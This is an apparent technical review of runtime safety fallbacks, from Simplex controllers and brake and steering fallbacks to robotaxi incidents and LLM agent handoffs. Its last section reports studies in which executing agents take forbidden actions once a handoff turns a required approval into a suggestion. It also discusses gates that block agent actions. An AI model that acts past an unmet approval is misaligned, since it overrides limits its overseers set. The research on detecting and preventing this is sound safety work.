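*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several verified fallbacks on a path-following robot. During a recovery, the switch may move from one fallback to another only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because the number of fallbacks is finite, the switch cannot alternate between them indefinitely. It returns control to the complex controller once the robot is inside a small ellipsoid around the path. In simulation, requiring the robot to go further into the ellipsoid, to 80% or 90% of the limit on V, made no consistent difference compared with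 returning control at the edge.

Jäger and colleagues argue that no minimum dwell time is necessary once the robot is inside the ellipsoid, because V is a shared Lyapunov function there. Their argument works well for the fallbacks, which reduce V, but less well for the complex controller, which may increase V, so safety still depends on the switching test.

All these automatic rules check the state of the machine, not whether the complex controller has recovered, so a persistent fault in that controller will drive the machine to the boundary again each time control returns to it. A limit on the number of automatic returns would end the cycle, much as the F-8's one-way rule did.

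### Separate hardware and hypervisors

Simplex began as software, so the fallback and the switch depended on the same operating system and processor as the complex controller they were guarding against. In *The System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved both to a separate programmable chip, whose logic circuits do not need an operating system, and left the complex controller on an ordinary processor. Software tools checked a description of the whole architecture and generated the hardware code from it.

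Bak, Chivukula and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum by injecting faults into the complex controller's software and its operating system. The system withstood both kinds of fault. They also applied the design to a heart pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker.

Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), added a check of the switching logic itself. Bak used model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a design for one that breaks a rule, and then generated the hardware code from the verified logic. Once configured, the chip behaves much like a fixed circuit. But a mistake in the model would be built into the hardware, and the arbiter limit still applies wherever the chip samples a signal from a processor on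 a different clock.

Separate hardware also helps against attackers. After the Stuxnet malware showed that industrial controllers were vulnerable, *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) combined Simplex with trusted hardware to keep the plant safe even if an attacker took over the main controller.

The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* detects a failed unit, activates a fallback on another and restores the fallback's stored values, all within 5 milliseconds. The test used a 4-millisecond control cycle, and the fallback had only 256 bits of stored values to restore. A car at 20 m/s would travel 10 cm in 5 milliseconds, compared with 4 m in the braking example.

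Nesti and colleagues put everything on one chip and separated the two sides with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides the processor cores, memory and devices between them. On the pendulum, the neural network runs under Linux and has no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The safe side runs a small real-time operating system. It sends measurements to the network, receives a proposed command, and decides whether to use that command.

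The safe side also takes over if no fresh command arrives in time. This could easily happen, because the control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving 24 microseconds to spare. When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the simple controller took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

The rover had a top speed of about 3 m/s. As it approached an obstacle, the safe side limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. In one test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safe side ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another, the experimenters imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's requested speeds. The safe side cut the speed on the bends, and the rover completed the course.

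| | Separate programmable hardware (2009) | Hypervisor (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fallback and switch run | In logic circuits on their own hardware | In software on the same chip as the neural network |
| If the complex controller's operating system fails | The fallback can continue | The fallback can continue |
| What both sides still depend on | Sensors and actuators | Sensors, actuators, the chip, its power supply and the hypervisor |
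| Main advantage | Less software to trust | Less weight and power than separate computers, and room for ordinary software |

The hypervisor design protects less well against hardware faults, and the amount of software that must be trusted varies. The pendulum's safe side was small, but the rover's ran a reduced version of Linux with drivers from the equipment makers. An error in that software could disable the fallback, and checking all of it would be much harder than checking a small circuit.

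### Sensors, brakes and the road

The switch and the complex controller often use the same sensors. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network steers by distances from a LiDAR (a laser scanner), and the safe side uses the same distances to decide whether to stop. If the LiDAR misses an obstacle, the network may drive towards it and the safe side will not intervene. The proof therefore covers the network's errors but not measurement errors.

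The rover's designers reduced this risk by choosing LiDAR, which measures distance directly, so the safe side needs no learned software to interpret its data. The camera's images go only to the neural network's side. A separate LiDAR for the safe side would protect against one unit failing, but not against conditions that affect both.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) states the limits of such a sensor more exactly. The paper is about self-driving cars and uses an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a LiDAR program without machine learning looks for obstacles that the learned driving system has missed. The program is certain to detect an obstacle x metres away only if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Low obstacles are therefore certain to be detected only at short range, which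 limits how fast the car can go and still be sure of stopping. The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. It also proposes that each perception component, which interprets sensor data, should output "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions no longer hold. The switch could then act on the warning, although a component that reports high confidence in a wrong output would not give one.

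Physical faults raise a similar problem because they change which states are recoverable. If the road is wet and the car in the braking example can manage only 3 m/s², a switch that still assumes 6 m/s² will act when the lorry is 37.3 m away. After the handover delay, the car has 33.3 m left to brake and hits the lorry at about 14 m/s. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that the original design may not work after a physical failure and propose a version for physical and software failures that occur together. A designer can also assume the worst braking from the start, but then the car would need almost 71 m of clear road at 20 m/s even in dry weather.

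### Computing the recoverable set

It is easy to check whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid usually leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. A more accurate set takes much more computation. If a designer divides each quantity in the state into 10 ranges, two quantities give 100 cells to check, and six give a million.

Jäger and colleagues do this work before the robot runs. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a path, and its state is just its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. They first find an ellipsoid of states that works for every path curvature they allow. They then divide the other states into cells and calculate bounds on where the robot could go from each cell in the next 3.5 seconds. If the bounds stay within 1 m of the path and end inside the ellipsoid, the cell joins the recoverable set. Otherwise, the program splits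 the cell and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one fallback, or roughly 40 hours for all 24 if each took as long. On the robot, the switch only has to look up the cells for the curvature of the path ahead. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

The robot had two fallbacks. Fallback A drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while fallback B drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. In each of 1,000 simulated runs per set-up, the complex controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The robot never went more than 0.982 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the complex controller took the robot an average of 0.439 m from the path before the switch acted, compared with 0.406 m for A alone and 0.392 m for B alone, so having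 both gave the complex controller slightly more freedom.

That simulation used the same equations as the calculation. The real robot had wheel slip and delays that the equations left out, and looking one control step ahead was no longer enough. The table gives the greatest distance from the path in tests on circles of three sizes, with deliberate steering faults.

| How far ahead the switch predicts | Fallback A | Fallback B | Both |
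|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 seconds) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 seconds) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 seconds) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 seconds) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Only the 15-step prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every test. With 10 steps, using both fallbacks was less safe than using either alone. The violations occurred when the switch went straight to fallback B.

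A neural network that had learned from a human operator then drove the robot around an outdoor course three times, with a 12-step prediction. Away from the start and finish, where breaks in the path triggered the switch, the robot stayed within 0.411 m of the path. The fallbacks took over three times, for about a second at most.

These results support Simplex as a practical safeguard, but on the real robot the proof no longer guaranteed safety. The extra prediction steps came from trial and error, and a different floor or a heavier load might require more. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and delays in the original calculation, which would strengthen the guarantee but enlarge the calculation.

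### The cost of switching too early

A cautious switch sometimes takes control from a complex controller that could have handled the situation. Nesti and colleagues faced this problem in a corridor about two metres wide, where large safety zones at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly. They shrank the side zones and relied on the neural network never commanding more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the network they had decided not to trust, and their own simulated attack doubled it.

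Some designs avoid a full handover. A safety filter changes the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires, while a blending design mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the simple one more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem within each control cycle and can switch on and off rapidly near the safety boundary. In a blend, the commands may cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle into the post.

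A fallback can also wait until the last safe moment to take over. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter works this way, though it takes over from a human pilot rather than a complex controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would probably have switched off a system that interrupted normal flying.

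The US Air Force began using the system in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the ground until the system pulled it up. This record is the strongest evidence from everyday service that an automatic switch based on recoverability can work. But the count of saves excludes needless activations, and an aircraft can recover reliably as long as it has enough height and speed. The system also needs an accurate map and position.

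Bansal and colleagues try to reduce unnecessary braking by letting the safety side and the learned system exchange information. In Perception Simplex, the safety side can only stop the car, but in Synergistic Simplex it can first report the obstacle to the learned system and request a new plan. It uses the new plan if the plan passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The safety proof still holds because every command either passes the check or comes from the verified fallback.

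The safety side can also use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it eases off the accelerator instead of braking when an obstacle is in the next lane. Under standard practice, a safety system may not rely on unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the information comes from a function that neither provides input to the obstacle detector nor depends on it.

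The lane information was tested in a driving simulator, with 10 runs for each combination in the table. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

| | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 runs, in 10.5 seconds on average |
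| Perception Simplex | No collisions, but finished no runs | Finished 1 run, in 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | No collisions, but finished no runs | Finished 7 runs, in 15.1 seconds on average |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. In the car's own lane, the car finished no runs with either design because each run ended once it braked to a halt. In a separate simulator whose planner could accept information about obstacles, asking for a new plan let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested the two exchanges together in one car.

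The lane information adds some risk if the learned system gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Suppose a lane error leads to a crash 20% of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety side half the time. If both errors occur, the paper's model gives a 20% chance of a crash for Perception Simplex, 56% for Synergistic Simplex and 92% for the learned system alone.

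Bansal and colleagues reply that neither Simplex design guarantees safety once the lane estimate is wrong, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. This is true, but how much the extra risk matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. In their test car, one neural network computed both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so a single cause could produce both errors.

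## Learned driving software and its fallbacks, 2018 to 2026

Self-driving cars have fallbacks at two levels. The lower level consists of the brakes and steering, where springs and valves can still determine what happens when the electronics fail. At the upper level, software determines where the car goes and also controls the handover from one program to another. A car can have a sound fallback at one level and a poor one at the other.

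### A brake pedal that works without power

In an electro-hydraulic braking system, the driver's foot does not normally put the brakes on. It tells a computer how hard to brake, and the computer does the rest. A common design works like this:

1. The pedal pushes fluid into a simulator, a small spring-loaded cylinder that makes the pedal feel normal, while a sensor measures how far the pedal has moved.
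2. The computer drives a motorised piston, which puts pressure on the fluid at the wheels.
3. Electric current holds a set of isolation valves shut, so the pedal's own fluid cannot reach the wheels.
4. If the power fails, springs open the isolation valves and close off the simulator. Fluid from the pedal now goes straight to the wheels.

The last step uses no software, but the driver has to push the brake pedal much harder. UN Regulation 13-H, which covers car brakes in many countries, allows for this. From 100 km/h, a car must stop within 70 m with its brakes working fully and within 168 m on the fallback. In 2004 Mercedes-Benz recalled about 680,000 cars because faults could put their electro-hydraulic brakes into fallback mode.

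The valves open only when they lose power. They stay shut if the computer still has power but asks for too little pressure, so a separate monitor has to detect the error and cut the current.

The fallback, which opens a path from the pedal to the wheels, also needs someone to press the pedal, so it does not work in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Driverless cars therefore need a second powered braking unit with its own electrical supply, which replaces a physically enforced fallback with redundancy. Heavy lorries have spring brakes that come on when air pressure is lost. Car brakes that clamped on when power failed would need neither a driver nor a second unit, but a blown fuse could then stop the car dead on a motorway, which would be dangerous.

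### Steering without a column

Ordinary power steering has a steel shaft from the steering wheel to the front wheels, so if the power fails, the steering gets heavier but no handover is needed. Steer-by-wire replaces the shaft with sensors and motors. The 2013 Infiniti Q50 had both steer-by-wire and a shaft. Electric current held a clutch in the shaft open, and if the current stopped, the clutch closed and reconnected the steering wheel to the front wheels.

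More recent cars have dropped the shaft and its clutch. Tesla's Cybertruck did so in 2023, followed by the NIO ET9 and versions of the Lexus RZ in 2025. Mercedes-Benz planned its own system for the EQS in 2026. These designs duplicate electrical parts such as motors, controllers and power supplies, so that if one fails, the others can keep steering. Mercedes-Benz adds a different kind of fallback. If the front steering fails completely, the car can still turn a little by steering its rear wheels and braking individual wheels.

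Unlike a clutch, duplicate electronics can keep steering a car that has no driver. But if one cause, such as a software error or water in a connector, disables both sets, a clutch that closes without current is better because it would still connect the steering wheel to the front wheels.

### Stopping when nobody takes over

The fallback at the upper level depends on who is responsible for driving. On the industry's automation scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, the driver supervises throughout at Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when asked, and at Level 4 the car must manage without a driver within set conditions. NVIDIA, which makes computers and software for self-driving cars, also distinguishes fallbacks by level in its safety report. After a failure at Level 2, the system returns control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, it must keep operating and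 reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, shows how long this can take. After asking the driver to take over, a car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it should then brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, it travels

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 524 m

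before it is stationary. For more than half a kilometre, the system that wanted to hand over has to go on driving.

A reactor's control rods have one safe position, but a car can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue to a better stopping place. Stopping in the lane is the simplest option but the most likely to obstruct others. Pulling over obstructs traffic less, but it requires the car to detect its surroundings, and that ability may be what has failed.

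### Two driving programs in one car

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. A classical system has separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, so engineers can inspect each part. NVIDIA's launch announcement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA says its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end stack for "core driving" and a parallel classical stack for redundancy and guardrails. DRIVE AV is a Level 2 system in the CLA, so the driver is the final fallback.

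The reason for the second stack is that nobody can test the learned one enough. Topan and Anand's group at NVIDIA give an example of the arithmetic in a technical brief, Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. Suppose a car must cause no more than one serious conflict at junctions in 20,000 hours. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of driving for T hours without one would be e^(−T/20,000). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

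T = 20,000 × ln 20 ≈ 60,000 hours

of faultless driving. The brief puts the usual target for fatal failures at one in 10 million to 100 million hours. By the same formula, even the lower figure would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one car driving day and night. NVIDIA fills the gap with simulation, whose realism it then has to prove as well.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published systems offer better benchmark results but few offer formal guarantees. It predicts that practical cars will need a runtime constraint on the learned planner.

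### What chooses between them

NVIDIA and its staff have described the choice in three ways.

- Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told the CES trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides. According to Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, a transcript of the speech, the learned stack drives if the evaluator is confident that it can do so safely. Otherwise control goes back to the classical stack.
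- Sarah Tariq, a vice president, described a choice between two paths. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car takes whichever is safer and more comfortable, usually the learned stack's.
- Ali Kani, who runs the automotive business, described a veto. The learned stack might see a gap and start to turn right at a red light, and the classical stack would block the turn where the law forbids it, he told Se, a journalist, during a test drive.

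All three may be true of different parts of the software, but each mechanism fails in a different way. A switch based on confidence does not trigger if the learned stack assigns high confidence to a wrong output. A choice between paths has to weigh comfort against safety, and the software could choose a comfortable path over a safer one when it should not. A veto works only for dangers that someone has written a rule about.

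None of these is quite the Simplex test, which checks whether the fallback could still recover from the next state. Confidence can stay high until the car is too close to a stopped lorry for any controller to brake in time. Huang presented the learned stack's reasoning as the answer to rare and strange situations, but confidence is presumably lowest in those situations, so the simpler classical stack would have to handle the hardest scenes. That is defensible if the classical stack only has to avoid a crash, but harder to defend if it also has to get the car through the junction.

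NVIDIA's public documents leave most of the handover unspecified. The product page for DRIVE AV says the two stacks are paired, but not what chooses between them. Huang did not say how the evaluator measures confidence, where the threshold lies, whether the evaluator is itself a neural network, or when control returns to the learned stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an academic review, repeats his account without adding a threshold. NVIDIA also calls its driving software the "Alpamayo Stack", after its family of learned models, and describes it as having "independent safety safeguards" and runtime monitoring. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" but does not say what they are independent of.

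Huang said the CLA has two of NVIDIA's Orin chips, while RoboHorizon says everything runs on one. If one chip runs both stacks, its failure stops both, and the driver has to take over. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes an operating system whose hypervisor isolates the vehicle controls from failures in other software. Rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking run alongside the learned model. This is strong separation for software, but NVIDIA describes no spring or fixed circuit that determines which stack drives.

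It is also hard to make a safeguard's perception independent of the system it checks. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) puts a guard between a learned driver and the controls. If a command breaks any of five rules, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that breaks none. The guard gets its picture of the scene from the learned driver's outputs. This avoids computing the scene twice, but the guard may also miss a pedestrian that the driver has missed.

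### Driving safely towards failure

A safeguard that only prevents crashes can still let a car drive to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) give a simulated car a mission to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas, and reach the goal within a fuel budget. They then corrupt its high-level commands so that, for example, it skips a checkpoint or takes a detour that would exceed the budget.

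Their monitor predicts several steps ahead before it accepts a command. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or the road's edge, and also if the mission could no longer succeed. The car then falls back on keeping its lane and slowing down. Each method faced 108 runs:

| Method | Missions completed | Runs where it detected a doomed mission | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
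| No safeguard | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Checking the mission's current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicting both driving and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The margins of error are 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is clear within this simulator. The monitor in the third row detected many impending failures and intervened constantly, but its car completed no more missions than a car with no safeguard, because the detections came too late.

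The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% at four steps, but only to 73% at eight. The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands when nothing was wrong, with no steady trend as it looked further ahead. These figures are weak evidence because every success rate in that test is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting.

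In a smaller trial, a neural network issued the commands. It completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a Simplex safeguard and 75% with the mission monitor, over 36 runs in each setup.

In all 30 of the monitor's failures in the main test, the fallback came on but was not enough. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining weakness is mostly in recovery, not detection. That seems right, although in nine of the 30 the monitor detected the problem late or never. Twenty-four of the 30 involved unsafe driving, often in dense traffic. Slowing down in lane did not guarantee safety and, unlike the simple controller in a Simplex design, had not been proved safe.

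### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

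The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the software to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. By the end of that second, the crash was unavoidable, and the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

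Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up pressure.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to rank commands if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with small variations and its own braking switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

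Detection failed first, then the one-second delay blocked the switch to emergency braking, and there was no independent fallback. The NTSB listed the operator's failure to watch the road first among the causes and also criticised Uber's safety management.

Of the four cases here, a physical device would have helped most in this one. The brakes needed a simple rule, like that of the reactor's priority module, that applies them if either system sends a braking command. A fixed circuit can apply that rule whatever Uber's program is doing. With such a circuit, Uber could not have made its own program the only one able to brake, though Volvo's detection would still have been software and its false alarms would sometimes have stopped the car needlessly. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on.

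### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at less than 8 mph.

According to Cruise's recall notice and the investigation the company commissioned, the software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to minor collisions of that kind by moving the car out of traffic. It also failed to detect that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs. The car made its final stop only when one wheel's speed differed from the others, which the software classified as a fault in the car.

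The pull-over worked as designed, but a detection error had led the software to choose the wrong fallback. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision.

An interlock could have enforced that by cutting power to the motor after any impact until a person had checked the car and reset it. Some older petrol cars had a similar switch, in which a jolt knocked a ball off its seat and cut off the fuel pump. But a person weighs only a few per cent as much as a car, so hitting one barely slows the car, and a mechanical switch sensitive enough to detect that would also trip on potholes. A more practical design would let the software detect the collision and have a separate circuit hold the car still afterwards. That would have worked in San Francisco, because the software had detected a collision and misclassified only its type. But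 it would also leave a car blocking the road after every scraped bumper.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day it describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to traffic congestion.

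A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. A modest team can serve a large fleet in ordinary traffic because the cars need help at different times, but a blackout is a common cause that makes them all need help at once.

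By Waymo's account, the cars recognised that the traffic lights were dark. Asking a person was reasonable for one car, but the fallback lacked the capacity to handle many cars asking at once. An interlock would not have sped up the responses, and backup batteries at the traffic lights would have helped more.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, with less reliance on human confirmation. The company says it introduced these confirmation checks out of caution in its early days. The safety of dropping some of them now depends on how often staff answered "no", and the account does not include that figure.

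The stopped cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Each car was following its own rules, but nothing coordinated the order in which they moved, a problem familiar from railway signalling.

### Wuhan, March 2026

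On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A traffic officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped. The police reported no injuries, and the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

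The official account gives no more detail, and Baidu had not explained the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported on the aftermath in April. The fullest explanation is in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping in place, and that several following vehicles ran into them. This is consistent with a "network issue" message shown inside one car and with the opinion of Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, both reported in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

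If the commentary is right, the cars correctly detected a lost connection and switched to the fallback as designed, but the designers had chosen a bad fallback. A stationary car is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a ring road after dark. As at Fukushima, where a power failure caused the valves to close, the design responded to a lost signal with one fixed action, and the same loss affected every unit at once.

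The human backup also failed for one passenger, who told reporters that his calls through the car's emergency button were repeatedly cut off and that he made more than 20 calls before customer service answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

An interlock that stopped each car when its connection dropped would have produced the same result more reliably. The cars needed enough onboard driving ability to leave the traffic lane without help. According to the Phoenix commentary, a draft compulsory Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require this. The car's own system would have to carry out a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

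China paused new robotaxi permits after the stoppage and resumed issuing them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan*). By 3 August, Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three districts of Wuhan.

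## Whether handover between AI components can be put under enforced order, 2024 to 2026

Robotaxis pass control between a handful of programs, and engineers wrote the rules for most of those handovers. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), AI that generates text and now also writes code and operates other software, have more handovers and looser rules for them. The models often determine what gets passed on and how it is described.

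A model router sends each request to one of several models, typically a cheap model for easy requests and a stronger one for hard requests. Some systems also change models partway through a job, so the new model must continue from the previous model's steps. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tests such changes on coding jobs and on tasks whose 3 to 12 requirements arrive one at a time.

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a file system or a web browser. In an agent-to-agent handoff, one agent gives another a new or unfinished task, usually as written text. Authority can pass with the task, because the receiving agent may be able to send messages or change settings that the first could not.

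An admission gate sits between a proposed action and the tool or machine that would carry it out, and can block the action. The most similar components in older systems are the priority module on a reactor valve and the storage device that rejects an out-of-date fencing token.

### What gets lost in a handoff

Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. With six expert annotators, they sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three categories: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Misalignment here means that agents lose track of one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. Standard message formats alone did not fix it.

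The failure rates in that study are out of date because its models are now old, but the problem remains. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that agents still often fail to combine the information each one holds, even when every message arrives. It also notes that a simpler system usually does better than a team of agents on the same budget, so leaving out a handoff may be the safest choice.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, gives a small example of information lost in a handover. A main agent delegated some coding to a sub-agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for the context. The finished program was supposed to review a contract that would arrive under the name "file_data", but that name did not reach the sub-agent. The sub-agent's code looked for "content", "data" and "b64" instead, so the program never received the contract. There is no such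 handover when one agent both reads the specification and writes the code.

A handover note can fail because the agent writing it has learned nothing useful, or because it leaves out something it knows. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) distinguishes the two using agents that play in worlds with hidden rules. An agent that knows none of the rules fails within one life, while an agent given them in 300 characters almost always succeeds. The experiment compares one agent that plays eight lives and remembers them all with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. Because the rules are a finite list of facts, the experimenters can mark each note fact by fact. The paper concludes that agents cannot pass on what they have not yet understood, and no message format will solve that problem.

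*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that the models best at recovering earlier evidence were not necessarily the best at continuing the work.

### Stops that turn into suggestions

For safety, the most serious thing to lose in a handoff is an instruction not to proceed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents invented office tasks, each with an unmet condition. In one, a summary needed a security approval before anyone could send it outside the company. A reviewing agent identified the missing approval, a model wrote a handoff, and an executing agent that could not see the full policy chose an action based on the handoff. In all 1,296 runs of the main test, the reviewer had found the problem.

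When the handoff carried the reviewer's finding as a set of fixed fields, every stop survived and no executor took a forbidden action. Handoffs written in prose did much worse. Among those that left the approval for somebody to deal with later, 76.7% no longer treated it as a condition, and executors took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. After several stages of summarising, the stop was no longer binding in 97.2% of handoffs, although executors took the forbidden action in only 31.9% of runs. The text often still mentioned the approval, for instance as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

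Sun and colleagues then took 64 damaged handoffs and repaired them in different ways, running each through two executors.

| Change to the damaged handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored: stop label, unmet condition, who can resolve it, safe alternative | 0.0% |
| Everything restored except the stop label | 7.0% |
| Everything restored except any one of the other fields | 0.0% |

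In a separate comparison, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the reason for stopping (the unmet condition) left them at 73.4%.

Telling the executor to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as damaged as before. A developer who looked only at the final actions would have missed the damage, and the next agent to read the same handoff might not have that instruction.

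The executor in these tests could still ignore the label. But putting the label in a separate field, rather than in a sentence of a summary, also lets a gate read it and refuse the action without interpreting prose.

### Gates that can refuse an action

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and operations made by the company MSBAI. Learned models propose and rank actions. A rules engine then checks each consequential action against fixed limits, such as permitted ranges and consistent units, and established physics software makes the final decision. Language models only translate what a person wants into the system's own format. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, lower its ranking, start a fallback or call a person.

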